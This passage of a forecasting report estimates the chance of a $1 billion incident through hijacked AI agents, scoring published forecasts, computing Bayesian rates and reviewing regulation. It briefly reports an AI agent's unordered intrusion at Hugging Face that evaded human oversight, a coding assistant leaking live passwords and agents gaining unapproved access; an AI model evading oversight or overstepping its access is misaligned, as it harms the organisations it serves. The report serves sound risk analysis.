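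Taken at face value, the experts' odds imply a hazard rate of about 0.03 events a year until the end of 2031, 0.05 a year until 2035 and 0.04 a year after that. This rate is much flatter than growth in the number of agents alone would suggest. The panel may expect defences and regulation to catch up, or few of its members may have thought about the question year by year.

Much of this risk does not involve hijacked agents. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon. An infrastructure error has no attacker, and in a cyberattack the attackers may be using their own AI. LEAP's question also leaves out the most likely kind of agent incident, a theft of a few billion dollars, because the loss would be far below $100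 billion and the theft would cause no deaths.

The way a survey divides up the risk also seems to matter, and people's estimates may add up to a higher total when they consider each danger separately. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. The 18 risks are surely not independent, but if they were, and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. MIT's definition includes harms that LEAP's does not, but its death threshold is 20,000 times higher, so one might have expected a total well below 62%.

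LEAP's odds could also be wrong if its members misjudge how fast AI is improving. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly.

LEAP's experts think a much worse catastrophe, one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, is more likely if AI progresses faster. They gave it a 1% chance by 2050 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If the panel's harm forecasts also underestimate the speed of progress, they are probably too low.

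### Forecasts of total cybercrime losses

LEAP's other relevant question was about the total losses from cybercrime that victims report to the FBI. These were nearly $21 billion in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The median expert's forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
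| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Even the rapid forecast, $70 billion in 2031, implies slower growth than in recent years. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. Reaching $70 billion would take growth of 22% a year, and reaching $46 billion would take only 14%. At 27% a year, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031. In the rapid scenario, experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

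These forecasts are of little use for predicting a single major incident. Many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages to cause much of the increase, and fraud of that kind can double the total without any one loss exceeding $1 billion. A single large theft can also distort the total. The two forecasts for 2026 differ by $6 billion, slightly less than the Binance thieves took. If the FBI's total for 2026 includes that theft, a year of slow progress could look like one of rapid progress.

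### RAND's question on state attacks

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a public forecasting site called the RAND Forecasting Initiative until recently. Its question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered disruption to critical national infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. The question opened on 19 December 2025 and drew 67 forecasters. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and no such attack happened.

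The thresholds for damage and AI involvement were both low. A two-hour outage or a loss of over $1 million could be enough damage, and using AI to write phishing messages would count if credible reports called the attack "AI-assisted" or something similar. A government or a major security company had to link the attack to a state, but the link did not have to be definitive.

Earlier forecasts were higher. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the crowd forecast was 15% in mid-February, down from 20% on 12 January. The shorter time remaining could account for most of that fall. At a constant hazard rate, a 20% chance over the 170 days from 12 January to the deadline becomes a 16% chance over the 135 days from 16 February.

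The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given - outcome)^2

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The crowd's February forecast of 15% scores (0.15 - 0)^2 = 0.0225 because the attack did not happen. If it had, the same forecast would have scored (0.15 - 1)^2, or about 0.72. Some sites add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

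The final forecast of 4% scores 0.0016, which is 14 times better than February's, but it was far easier to make because the question was close to its deadline. A fair comparison of forecasters uses forecasts made on the same day.

Brier scores also differ little between good and bad forecasters when the event is rare. If an event happens once in ten years, a forecaster who gives it 10% every year averages 0.09, and one who gives it 0% every year averages 0.10. The second forecaster ruled out something that then happened, but scores only 0.01 worse.

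RAND's criteria excluded some obvious candidates. RAND introduced the question by citing more than 4,000 Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine in 2024, but attacks there could not count because Ukraine is not in the G20.

The deadline may have mattered even more. The Binance theft, which the FBI blames on North Korea, came four months after the deadline, and the loss was thousands of times larger than $1 million. RAND's list of qualifying uses of AI includes "AI-assisted lateral movement", meaning help in moving between computers inside a network, and Binance says the attackers used its internal tool in roughly this way. If the question had run to the end of 2026, RAND would have had to decide whether a cryptocurrency exchange is critical infrastructure and in which country the disruption took place. Those two rulings could have determined whether forecasters scored well or badly, even if they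 had judged the danger perfectly.

### Metaculus and Manifold

In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, a 2023 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred asked whether such a disaster would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave this a probability of about 1%, and it did not happen. Their forecast earned a Brier score of about 0.0001, but anyone who knew only that no such disaster had ever occurred could have done as well.

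Three more questions, which Metaculus listed beside the one from dschwarz and will_aldred, were still open in about October 2025:

- Forecasters gave an 11% chance that a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a significant power blackout in the United States before 2028.
- They gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032.
- They gave a 40% chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032.

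The blackout question is closest to this report's subject, because the attackers would have to target the AI itself. However, it covers only one form an incident could take, and one of the least likely.

The 40% forecast is very hard to reconcile with LEAP's. An event that kills 1,000 people or does $200 billion in damage also passes LEAP's lower thresholds, so the LEAP experts' probability over the same period should be at least as high, but it comes to about 16%. Either one group is badly wrong or the two groups understand "AI malfunction" and "AI-driven event" very differently. A forecaster who had seen only one of these numbers would probably trust it too much.

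Manifold is a site where people bet, mostly with play money, on questions written by other users. In *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, 100 deaths would also meet the threshold, because the rules count each death as a $10 million loss. The table shows the odds in October 2025 and Manifold's odds from three months earlier.

| Event by the end of | July 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
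| 2025 | 15% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% |
| 2027 | 45% | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% | 54% |
| 2029 | 55% | 62% |
| 2030 | 71% | 71% |

Over three months, traders cut nine points from the odds of an event by the end of 2026 but left the odds of one by the end of 2027 unchanged. Taken literally, this means that the chance of a first event in 2027, if none came earlier, rose from 17% to 27%. The market had only about 70 traders, so it is more likely that nobody updated the later years. The yearly figures are too noisy to show a trend in the hazard rate.

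All these odds predate the Binance theft by a year. Under the market's rules, the theft probably should not count. The incident must result directly from the AI's own decisions, actions or output, and must be one that would not have happened without the AI. The market's creator has said that an AI serving only as a "research assistant", without control of the plan, does not qualify. On the public evidence, Binance's tool was closer to a research assistant than to an AI running the theft.

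But the creator has also said that a year with only borderline events may resolve as "not applicable", so the outcome of a bet on 2026 depends partly on how the creator classifies Binance.

A second market, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, requires damage of over $100 million in 2026 to resolve "yes", and stood at 25% in May. The Hugging Face intrusion fits the market's description of a system that evades human oversight, but no published estimate puts the damage near $100 million. With less than a month left, the market will probably resolve "no".

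### What companies predicted for 2026

Forrester, a company that sells research and advice, published *Predictions 2026* at the start of October 2025. The report predicted that an agentic AI deployment "will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals", but gave no probability.

The first half of Forrester's forecast has probably come true. Forrester explained that agents without proper controls may sacrifice accuracy for speed, so it had in mind agents that go wrong by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025) reads it the same way. The Hugging Face intrusion and the coding assistant that leaked live passwords both fit, although an internal evaluation might not strictly count as a "deployment". The second half requires somebody to lose their job. No dismissal appears in the public accounts of the incidents examined earlier, and companies often keep such decisions private,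 so this half may never be settled.

The prediction also changed as others repeated it. Knowles (2025), in *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026*, described it as a forecast of the first public breach to stem from agentic AI. A critic could say that this version was already wrong when it appeared, because attackers had stolen the Drift chat agent's tokens in August 2025.

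In SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insights 2026*, Michael Freeman, head of threat intelligence at the security company Armis, predicted that by mid-2026 at least one large multinational company would suffer a breach caused or greatly aided by "a fully autonomous agentic AI system". He described a single operator who points a swarm of agents at a target and lets them plan and carry out the whole attack.

No publicly known attack had clearly done this by the end of June. The spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 came close, but people still made several of its main decisions. The Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody had ordered, followed in July. Freeman's wording is loose enough that he could claim to have been right if July counts as "mid-2026", but the intrusion was nothing like the event he described, so it seems fairer to call the forecast wrong.

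SecurityWeek compared this with a more cautious forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 because skilled attackers would have to stay involved. The NCSC's forecast underestimated progress in the laboratory, where two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's Zero Energy network by December, but it has held up so far for real attacks by criminals or states.

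Other predictions cannot be scored. Insurance Journal's *AI Agents Could Overtake Human Error as Leading Cause of Data Breaches* (2026) covers a forecast from Experian, which helps companies respond to breaches. Experian describes almost exactly the event this report is about, in which hackers use their own agents to disrupt the control of a victim's agents and steal money or information. But Experian says only that this "could" happen, so no outcome would prove the forecast wrong.

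*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) predicts that attackers will target AI agents and their credentials within 6 to 18 months. It gives no probability and does not say how many attacks would make the forecast correct. Attackers were already stealing agents' tokens in 2025, so on a loose reading the forecast was true before it was written.

### The emergency debate that did not happen

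The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next year. The 2025 edition predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN.

Unusually, the State of AI Report team then published a test for its own prediction. *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* explains that the prediction would come true only if the Security Council held an urgent session in response to a specific attack. Another scheduled high-level debate on AI, like the one the Council held in September 2025, would not be enough.

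No such emergency session is known to have taken place. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) nevertheless grades the prediction "Partial", because AI risks reached the Security Council on 23 September 2026. That grade is generous, since the Council had discussed AI before anyone made the prediction, and another discussion is not progress towards an emergency session. The prediction is a miss by the team's own earlier test. Its wording was clear enough, so the grading error lies in how the team judged events.

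The regrade would barely change the overall record. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions since 2018, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% counting partial hits as half. In the latest year, only 2 of 10 predictions were hits. In an analysis of the predictions from 2018 to 2024, those about industry scored 75% and those about geopolitics 38%, again counting partial hits as half.

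The team also says that its misses were usually about timing. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war. It graded that a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. The emergency debate may also happen later than predicted, but a forecast with a one-year deadline is still wrong if the event comes after it.

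One of the nine predictions for 2027 is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading lab's closed model. The prediction specifies a clear event and a deadline but no probability, so it can count towards the team's hit rate but cannot receive a meaningful Brier score. Such a theft would count as the incident forecast in this report only if the thieves used a compromised agent and the loss was large enough.

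### Errors of judgement, errors of wording and commercial interests

| Forecast | Forecaster | Probability | Outcome so far | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attack using AI disrupts G20 infrastructure by July 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 20% in January, 4% at the end | No | No clear error |
| AI cyberattack causes a $1 billion infrastructure disaster before 2025 | Metaculus users | About 1% | No | No clear error |
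| AI causes $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2026 | Manifold | 25% in October 2025 | Open | Wording |
| Agentic AI causes a public breach and dismissals in 2026 | Forrester | None | First half probably yes, second half unknown | Wording |
| Autonomous AI breaches a global enterprise by mid-2026 | Armis | None | Probably no | Mostly judgement |
| AI attack triggers an emergency NATO or UN debate | State of AI Report | None | No | Judgement |

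The forecasts that give probabilities have no clear errors, partly because they are hard to prove wrong. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 15% chance, about six in seven of them don't happen. Showing whether these crowds overestimate or underestimate the chance of AI incidents would take dozens of similar questions, and only two have resolved.

In the two clear errors of judgement, forecasters expected harm, or the reaction to it, too early. Todd found the opposite error in forecasts of AI capabilities, which were expected too late. Harm can come later than expected even when capabilities come sooner, because an attack also needs someone with a motive, a victim with something worth taking and a way to profit. Forecasters should therefore be wary of raising the odds of harm in proportion to every surprise about what AI can do.

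Companies that sell security gain from predictions of imminent attacks, and they lose little when the attacks don't come. Armis' *2026 Cybersecurity Predictions* (2025) is an e-book subtitled "The Future of AI-Driven Defense", with contributions from the company's founders and its president. Forrester's prediction recommends the company's own security framework and ends with an invitation to book a session with its advisers. Benaich (2026) has a different interest. He writes in *The State of AI Report 2026* that he has invested in AI companies since 2013.

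The predictions may still be right, and these companies often see attacks before anyone else does. Their predictions would be more useful if they published every result, which the State of AI Report does much better than Forrester. Its team publicly grades each prediction, gives a reason, and warns readers to be suspicious of those it marks as partial. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025) reviews only "some of" the company's hits and misses, so readers cannot calculate a hit rate from it.

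## Calculating the probability and timing

None of these published forecasts covers the event in the two model questions, so a forecaster has to calculate a probability from the record and judgement. The estimates below use the $1 billion threshold and give the chance of at least one qualifying incident between 1 January 2027 and the end of 2027, 2028 or 2030, allowing a further year for public attribution. Two methods give very different answers, largely because they treat the Binance theft differently.

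### Updating a rate from the record

The first method counts the qualifying incidents since companies began using agents widely. It makes three assumptions:

- Widespread use began in January 2025, so the record is two years long.
- Incidents happen independently of one another.
- The hazard rate in 2027 will be the same as in 2025 and 2026. (The next calculation drops this one.)

Estimating the rate by dividing events by years works badly with such a short record. One event in two years gives a rate of 0.5 a year and a 39% chance of another within a year. A record with no events gives a rate of zero, which implies that the incident is impossible. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020), a statistical review, warns against relying on a single estimated rate unless the future period is short compared with the record.

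A forecaster can instead consider every possible rate and weight each by how plausible it is. The forecaster starts with a prior, the set of weights before seeing any data, and updates it with the record. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who knows very little, gives each rate a weight proportional to 1 divided by the rate's square root. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) explains why it uses these weights. One astronomer might estimate the number of meteors per hour and another the average time between meteors, and their priors should be compatible because they are studying the same thing.

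After the update, the weights follow a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with two settings, a and b. Here a is the number of events plus 0.5, and b is the length of the record. The prior therefore acts like half an event added to the count. For any given rate, the chance of no events in a future period t is exp(-rate x t). Averaging that over the gamma distribution gives (b/(b+t))^a, so

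P(at least one event in t) = 1 - (b/(b+t))^a

| Step | One past event | No past events |
|---|---|---|
| a = events + 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| b = years of record | 2 | 2 |
| t = years ahead | 1 | 1 |
| b/(b+t) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| (b/(b+t))^a | 0.544 | 0.816 |
| Chance of at least one event | 46% | 18% |

The figure is 46% on the broad reading of the question, which counts Binance, and 18% on the strict reading, which does not. Whether Binance counts explains the entire difference.

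Neither figure is precise. With one event, the 95% range for the rate is about 0.05 to 2.3 a year, which gives a chance of 5% to 90%. The 46% also depends on when widespread use began. It would be 35% if use began a year earlier and 65% if it began a year later.

The choice of prior matters most when there are no events. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) recommends a similar formula that adds one event to the count instead of half an event. It gives 56% with one past event and 33% with none. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule's estimate will be too high when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the record is still short, and both conditions fit the strict question well.

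### Measuring the record in agent use

Because risk grows with exposure, the forecaster can measure b and t in units of exposure instead of years. Open Philanthropy similarly used researcher-years and computing power, as well as calendar time, to forecast artificial general intelligence.

Suppose that exposure doubles each year and risk is proportional to it. Doubling is close to the 2.2-fold rise in the hazard rate estimated earlier for 2027. If 2025 had 1 unit of exposure and 2026 had 2, the record covers 3 units, and 2027 will add 4. With b = 3 and t = 4, b/(b+t) is 3/7, or 0.429. If there has been one past event, the chance of another in 2027 is 1 - 0.429^1.5, or 72%. If there have been none, the chance of a first is 1 - 0.429^0.5, or 35%.

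Growth cannot continue at that pace indefinitely, so we also assume that exposure grows by 40% a year after 2027, which adds 5.6 units in 2028, 7.8 in 2029 and 11 in 2030.

| Incident by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One past event, constant exposure | 46% | 65% | 81% |
| One past event, growing exposure | 72% | 88% | 97% |
| No past events, constant exposure | 18% | 29% | 42% |
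| No past events, growing exposure | 35% | 51% | 69% |

The 72% looks too high, because qualifying incidents can't be more common than $1 billion cyberattacks of all kinds. The Loop lists three attacks of at least $800 million since May 2023 (MOVEit, Change Healthcare and CDK), and Bybit and Binance make five. MOVEit should not count towards the rate because it marks the start of the period. The other four attacks occurred over three and a half years, which is about 1.1 a year, or a 68% chance of at least one in the next year. The first method therefore gives attacks through compromised agents a higher probability in 2027 than the recent rate gives $1 billion attacks of any kind. That could be right only if very large attacks became much more frequent.

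### Multiplying the factors

The second method starts with large supply chain attacks and works out what fraction would qualify:

qualifying incidents per year = rate of $1 billion attacks x share in which an agent is decisive x chance of public attribution

This approach has precedents. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of an attack's steps when every step is necessary. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds a separate model for each scenario and gives every input three values. The low, central and high values below are assumptions, but each has some basis.

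The earlier estimate for the rate of $1 billion supply chain attacks was 0.4 a year. The low value of 0.2 comes from counting only NotPetya and Bybit. The high value of 0.9 is the top of the confidence interval for three events in ten years.

The share of attacks in which an agent is decisive is the hardest to estimate, because no agent has yet been decisive in an attack of this size. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), which covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, provides a rough upper bound. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the proportion of incidents involving AI models and applications rose to 21% from 13% a year earlier.

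Many of those AI systems were probably not agents, and few can have caused the decisive harm. About 27% of these breaches, or about 6% of the whole sample, came through compromised plug-ins, applications or the interfaces between programs. The low value is half of that 6%, or 3%. The central value is 10%, about half of IBM's 21%. The high value is 30%, close to what another year of growth at the same pace would give if every such breach were decisive.

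For attribution, the low value is 25%, the central value 60% and the high value 80%. The low value is based on the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026), which reports that only 24% of US breach notices in the first half of 2026 described how the attackers got in, the lowest share the center has recorded. The other two values are higher because those notices cover 1,803 compromises of every size, whereas a $1 billion loss attracts outside investigators, regulators and journalists.

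These shares are for 2027, so that year needs no adjustment for growth. After that, the hazard rate rises by 40% a year, as in the first method. Growth above about 49% a year would push the high case's share past 100% by 2030. At 40%, the total expected number of incidents by the end of 2028 is 2.4 times the figure for 2027, and by the end of 2030 it is 7.1 times. The Poisson formula converts these totals into probabilities.

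| Case | Attacks per year | Agent's share | Attribution | Qualifying incidents in 2027 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 3% | 25% | 0.0015 | 0.15% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Central | 0.4 | 10% | 60% | 0.024 | 2% | 6% | 16% |
| High | 0.9 | 30% | 80% | 0.216 | 19% | 40% | 78% |

The low and high cases are more extreme than they look, because each needs all three inputs to be at the same end of their ranges. If the inputs vary independently, a fairer range for 2027 is about 0.5% to 9%. To calculate each end of this range, take the logarithm of the ratio between each input's value at that end and its central value, square the logarithms, add them and take the square root. This gives the logarithm of the ratio between that end and the central estimate.

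The share affects the central estimate most. Varying it alone gives a 2027 figure between 0.7% and 7%, compared with 1% to 5% for the rate and 1% to 3% for attribution.

### Why the methods disagree

For 2027, the first method gives 72% on the broad definition, where the agent need only be a step in the attack, and 35% on the strict definition, where the agent must be decisive. The second method gives 2% on the strict definition, so the fair comparison is with 35%. On the broad definition, a share of 30% seems reasonable for 2027, which raises the second method's central estimate to 7%, compared with 72% from the first.

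The two methods also cover different events. The second method covers only supply chain attacks, so it leaves out events like the Binance theft, even though cryptocurrency theft is the most likely form of a qualifying incident.

A third reason is that the first method ignores what is known about large cyber losses. It would use the same Jeffreys prior for meteor strikes as for $1 billion thefts. With only 3 units of record, the half event added by the prior has a large effect, and on the strict reading it accounts for the whole 35%. The second method's weakness is that it relies on ten years of history, most of it from before companies used agents, and its estimate would barely change if an agent incident happened tomorrow.

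### Combining them without counting Binance twice

The second method's estimate can replace the Jeffreys prior in the first method. This makes more sense than averaging the two answers, because there is no good reason to give them equal weight. The second method must then exclude the Binance theft completely, or the theft will count in both the prior and the record.

The second method also needs a broader rate that includes attacks that do not go through a supplier. Leaving out Binance, six cyberattacks of $1 billion or more have occurred since 2017: NotPetya, WannaCry, MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CDK and Bybit. Raising that rate of 0.6 a year by a third, as with supply chain attacks, gives 0.8. This may be too high, because much of the loss at Change Healthcare and CDK was lost business, or too low, because Johansmeyer excludes large losses with a single victim.

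On the broad reading, the expected number of qualifying incidents in 2027 is 0.8 x 0.3 x 0.6, or 0.144. Since 2027 contains 4 units of exposure, that is 0.036 per unit. The new prior keeps the half event from the Jeffreys prior, so it is still easy for evidence to change, but spreads it over enough exposure to give the right average:

0.5 / 0.036 = 13.9 units

Adding the actual record of 3 units gives b = 16.9. If Binance counts, a is 1.5, and the chance of an incident in 2027 is 1 - (16.9/20.9)^1.5, or 27%. If it does not, a is 0.5 and the chance is 10%. Under the broad reading, Binance has about a 90% chance of still counting when the attribution deadline arrives, so the weighted chance of an incident in 2027 is 26%.

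The strict calculation is the same, except that the agent's share is 10% and there are no past events.

| Incident by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reading, Binance counts | 27% | 49% | 77% |
| Broad reading, Binance does not count | 10% | 20% | 39% |
| Broad reading, weighted | 26% | 46% | 73% |
| Strict reading | 4% | 9% | 22% |

On the broad reading, the next incident has about an even chance of happening before early 2029. On the strict reading, it will probably not happen by the end of 2030.

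The figures for later years depend heavily on how fast exposure grows. The broad figure for 2030 is 73%, but it would be 60% if exposure stopped growing after 2027 and 86% if it kept doubling every year.

### What moves the result most

The definition affects the forecast more than any estimate does. Moving from the broad reading to the strict one cuts the 2027 forecast from 26% to 4%. Whether Binance counts has the next largest effect, followed by the three factors, which have equal effects because they are multiplied together. Halving any one of them lowers the forecast to 16%, and raising any one by half increases it to 32%, although raising attribution that much would make it nearly certain.

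Growth in the number of agents has less effect on the forecast for 2027. The forecast falls to 22% if the number only doubles and rises to 35% if it grows fivefold. These figures use the earlier assumption that the hazard rate grows more slowly than the number of agents.

Open Philanthropy's forecast of general AI varied in a similar way. Its central estimate for 2036 was about 8%, but other choices its analyst found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. A forecaster who publishes 26% should also publish a range. For 2027, about 10% to 45% seems reasonable.

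### The case for a lower number

Companies may now restrict their agents faster than attackers learn to use them. In a follow-up to IBM's survey, 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models could do, whereas only 64% had planned to after suffering a breach. Plans are weaker evidence than actual spending, but the Binance theft gives exchanges especially strong reason to follow through on theirs.

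People are also still easier to fool than many systems. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 62% of breaches involve a human element, such as a deceived employee or a mistake. An attacker who can persuade an engineer to install malware may not need to hijack an agent. This supports a low estimate on the strict reading but is weaker evidence about the broad one, because an attacker can deceive a person and hijack an agent in the same attack, as happened at Binance.

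Attribution could be as rare for large incidents as for small ones. If only a quarter of qualifying incidents received a clear public explanation, the broad forecast for 2027 would fall to 14%. If agents also played a part in only 15% of large attacks and their number merely doubled, the forecast would fall to about 6%.

### The case for a higher number

Agents are gaining access that nobody has approved. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%. Security teams cannot restrict tools they don't know about, and most forecasts based on official deployments will not count them.

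Shared components make each successful attack larger. The Identity Theft Resource Center counted 38 supply chain attacks in the first half of 2026 that affected 206 organisations, an average of more than five per attack. The X-Force Threat Intelligence Index (IBM, 2026) reports that major supply chain and third-party breaches quadrupled over five years. That is growth of about 32% a year, so an estimate based on the ten-year average may be too low. However, the breaches IBM counts as major are far more common than $1 billion losses, whose number has grown much more slowly.

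Attacks are also getting cheaper and faster. IBM says attackers can launch them for thousands of dollars while the resulting breaches cost millions, and Verizon says AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a software flaw from months to hours. Both companies sell security services, but the tests of hacking ability described earlier support the same conclusion.

The broad forecast for 2027 would be about 54% if large attacks of every kind rose to 1.1 a year, agents played a part in 45% of them, 80% of the cases were publicly attributed, and the number of agents grew fivefold. Few people would accept all of these assumptions, or all of those behind the 6% forecast. The lower case has better evidence on attribution, and the higher one has better evidence on access and speed, but neither seems strong enough to move the central estimate far from one in four.

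### Observations that should move the forecast

The table below shows how much the probability changes when we change one input at a time. Unless marked otherwise, each change is measured from the baseline of 26% for the broad reading in 2027.

| Observation | Direction | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| The Binance review finds that the AI tool contributed nothing | Down | To 10% |
| A second qualifying incident happens in the first half of 2027 | Up | Chance of another in the following 12 months rises from 29% to 43% |
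| No qualifying incident happens in 2027 | Slightly down | Forecast for 2028 falls from 35% to 30% |
| Surveys suggest that agents play a part in 45% of large attacks, not 30% | Up | To 32% |
| Exchanges halve the risk of very large thefts, for example by having several people approve each transfer | Down | To 19% |
| The number of agents at large organisations grows fivefold | Up | To 35% |
| Large companies let agents send payments from their main reserves, which doubles the share of attacks in which an agent is decisive | Up | Strict forecast rises from 4% to 7% |
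| A hijacked agent itself causes a loss of over $100 million | Up | Strict forecast rises from 4% to 5% |

A year without an incident is weak evidence of safety, because most years might pass without one even at a hazard rate high enough to worry about. A second incident is much more informative because the record is so short.

The last row counts a $100 million loss as about an eighth of a $1 billion loss, an assumption based on how much rarer the larger losses are. A forecaster could reasonably change the estimate more if the case revealed a method that would work just as well against a richer victim.

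### Common mistakes

It is better to start the record when companies began using agents, because that date doesn't depend on when the first theft happened. An easy mistake is to start it at the Binance theft, the event that prompted the question. That gives one event in 37 days, from which the Jeffreys formula calculates a 97% chance of another within a year. Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving out the first event when it determines where the record begins.

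Formulas designed for cases where little is known can also mislead when an event has never happened. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that Laplace's rule, an older formula of this kind, typically overestimates the probability of such events because it gives them a 50% chance in the first period. The Jeffreys prior has a milder form of the same problem, so the strict forecast should be nearer 4% than 35%.

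A forecaster can count the same evidence more than once without noticing. For example, they might use the Binance theft to raise the event count, the agent's share and the chance of attribution. Trends can also be counted twice. The rise in IBM's figure from 13% to 21% already reflects growing use of AI, so multiplying a share based on it by the expected growth in agents for the same year would double-count that growth.

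When the inputs depend on one another, each probability must be conditional on the events before it. Forecasters should estimate the chance of attribution for a $1 billion attack in which an agent was decisive, which may be very different from the chance for an ordinary breach. For example, if hijacked agents tend to leave poor logs, the average across all breaches will be too high.

Finally, two numbers from the same study may describe different things. IBM's announcement of its 2026 study gives an average cost of $4.99 million for all breaches and $6 million for malicious breaches in which attackers used AI. The section on base rates wrongly treated the difference as a 20% rise in a year.

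## How a major incident might change regulation

A forecaster may also have to predict how governments would respond to a major incident. Past cyberattacks are the best guide, and they suggest that the size of the loss affects the response less than one might expect.

### What earlier cyberattacks changed

The SolarWinds intrusion became public on 13 December 2020. President Biden responded 150 days later, on 12 May 2021, with an executive order on cybersecurity. The order relied mainly on the government's power as a customer, directing agencies to set security standards for the software they buy and to remove contract terms that stopped suppliers from sharing information about breaches. Officials had been preparing it since at least February, so the text was nearly ready when ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline on 7 May.

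Colonial carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. It shut its pipeline for about six days, and many petrol stations in the Southeast ran dry. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, had until then relied on voluntary guidelines. Three weeks after the attack, it ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. A second directive, on 20 July, required specific protective measures. TSA could act this quickly because it already had the power to issue security directives without the usual public comment period.

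NotPetya did far more damage than the Colonial Pipeline attack but led to little new US law. The US government blamed Russia's military in February 2018, eight months after the attack, and imposed sanctions in March. It placed no new duties on victims such as the drug company Merck.

Three things seem to explain why the Colonial Pipeline attack changed US regulation more than NotPetya did. First, officials already had a draft order after SolarWinds, and TSA already had legal powers over pipelines. Second, the public noticed the Colonial attack immediately, although the ransom was only about $4.4 million. NotPetya's American victims lost much more, but few of their customers faced shortages. Third, a foreign military was responsible for NotPetya, so the government could treat it as a matter of foreign policy.

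New legislation takes much longer. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) to concerns that arose after SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. Congress passed the act in March 2022, 15 months after SolarWinds, but left the details to the cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline for finishing it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still awaiting approval on 10 November. Almost six years after SolarWinds, most critical infrastructure companies are still not required to report incidents to CISA.

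A forecast question about new regulation should state whether it is about a proposal, an enacted law or a requirement that has taken effect. The question "Will Congress respond to SolarWinds with a reporting law?" would have resolved "yes" in 2022, but a question about when companies must start reporting would still be open.

### Reporting duties that already exist

Several laws would apply to an incident in 2027 even if no government passed anything new.

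| Rule | Who must report | Main deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours | Reporting duty in force since 11 September 2026 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
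| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | No practical effect until the high-risk rules start, in December 2027 at the earliest |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
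| CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure organisations | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Final rule not yet in force |

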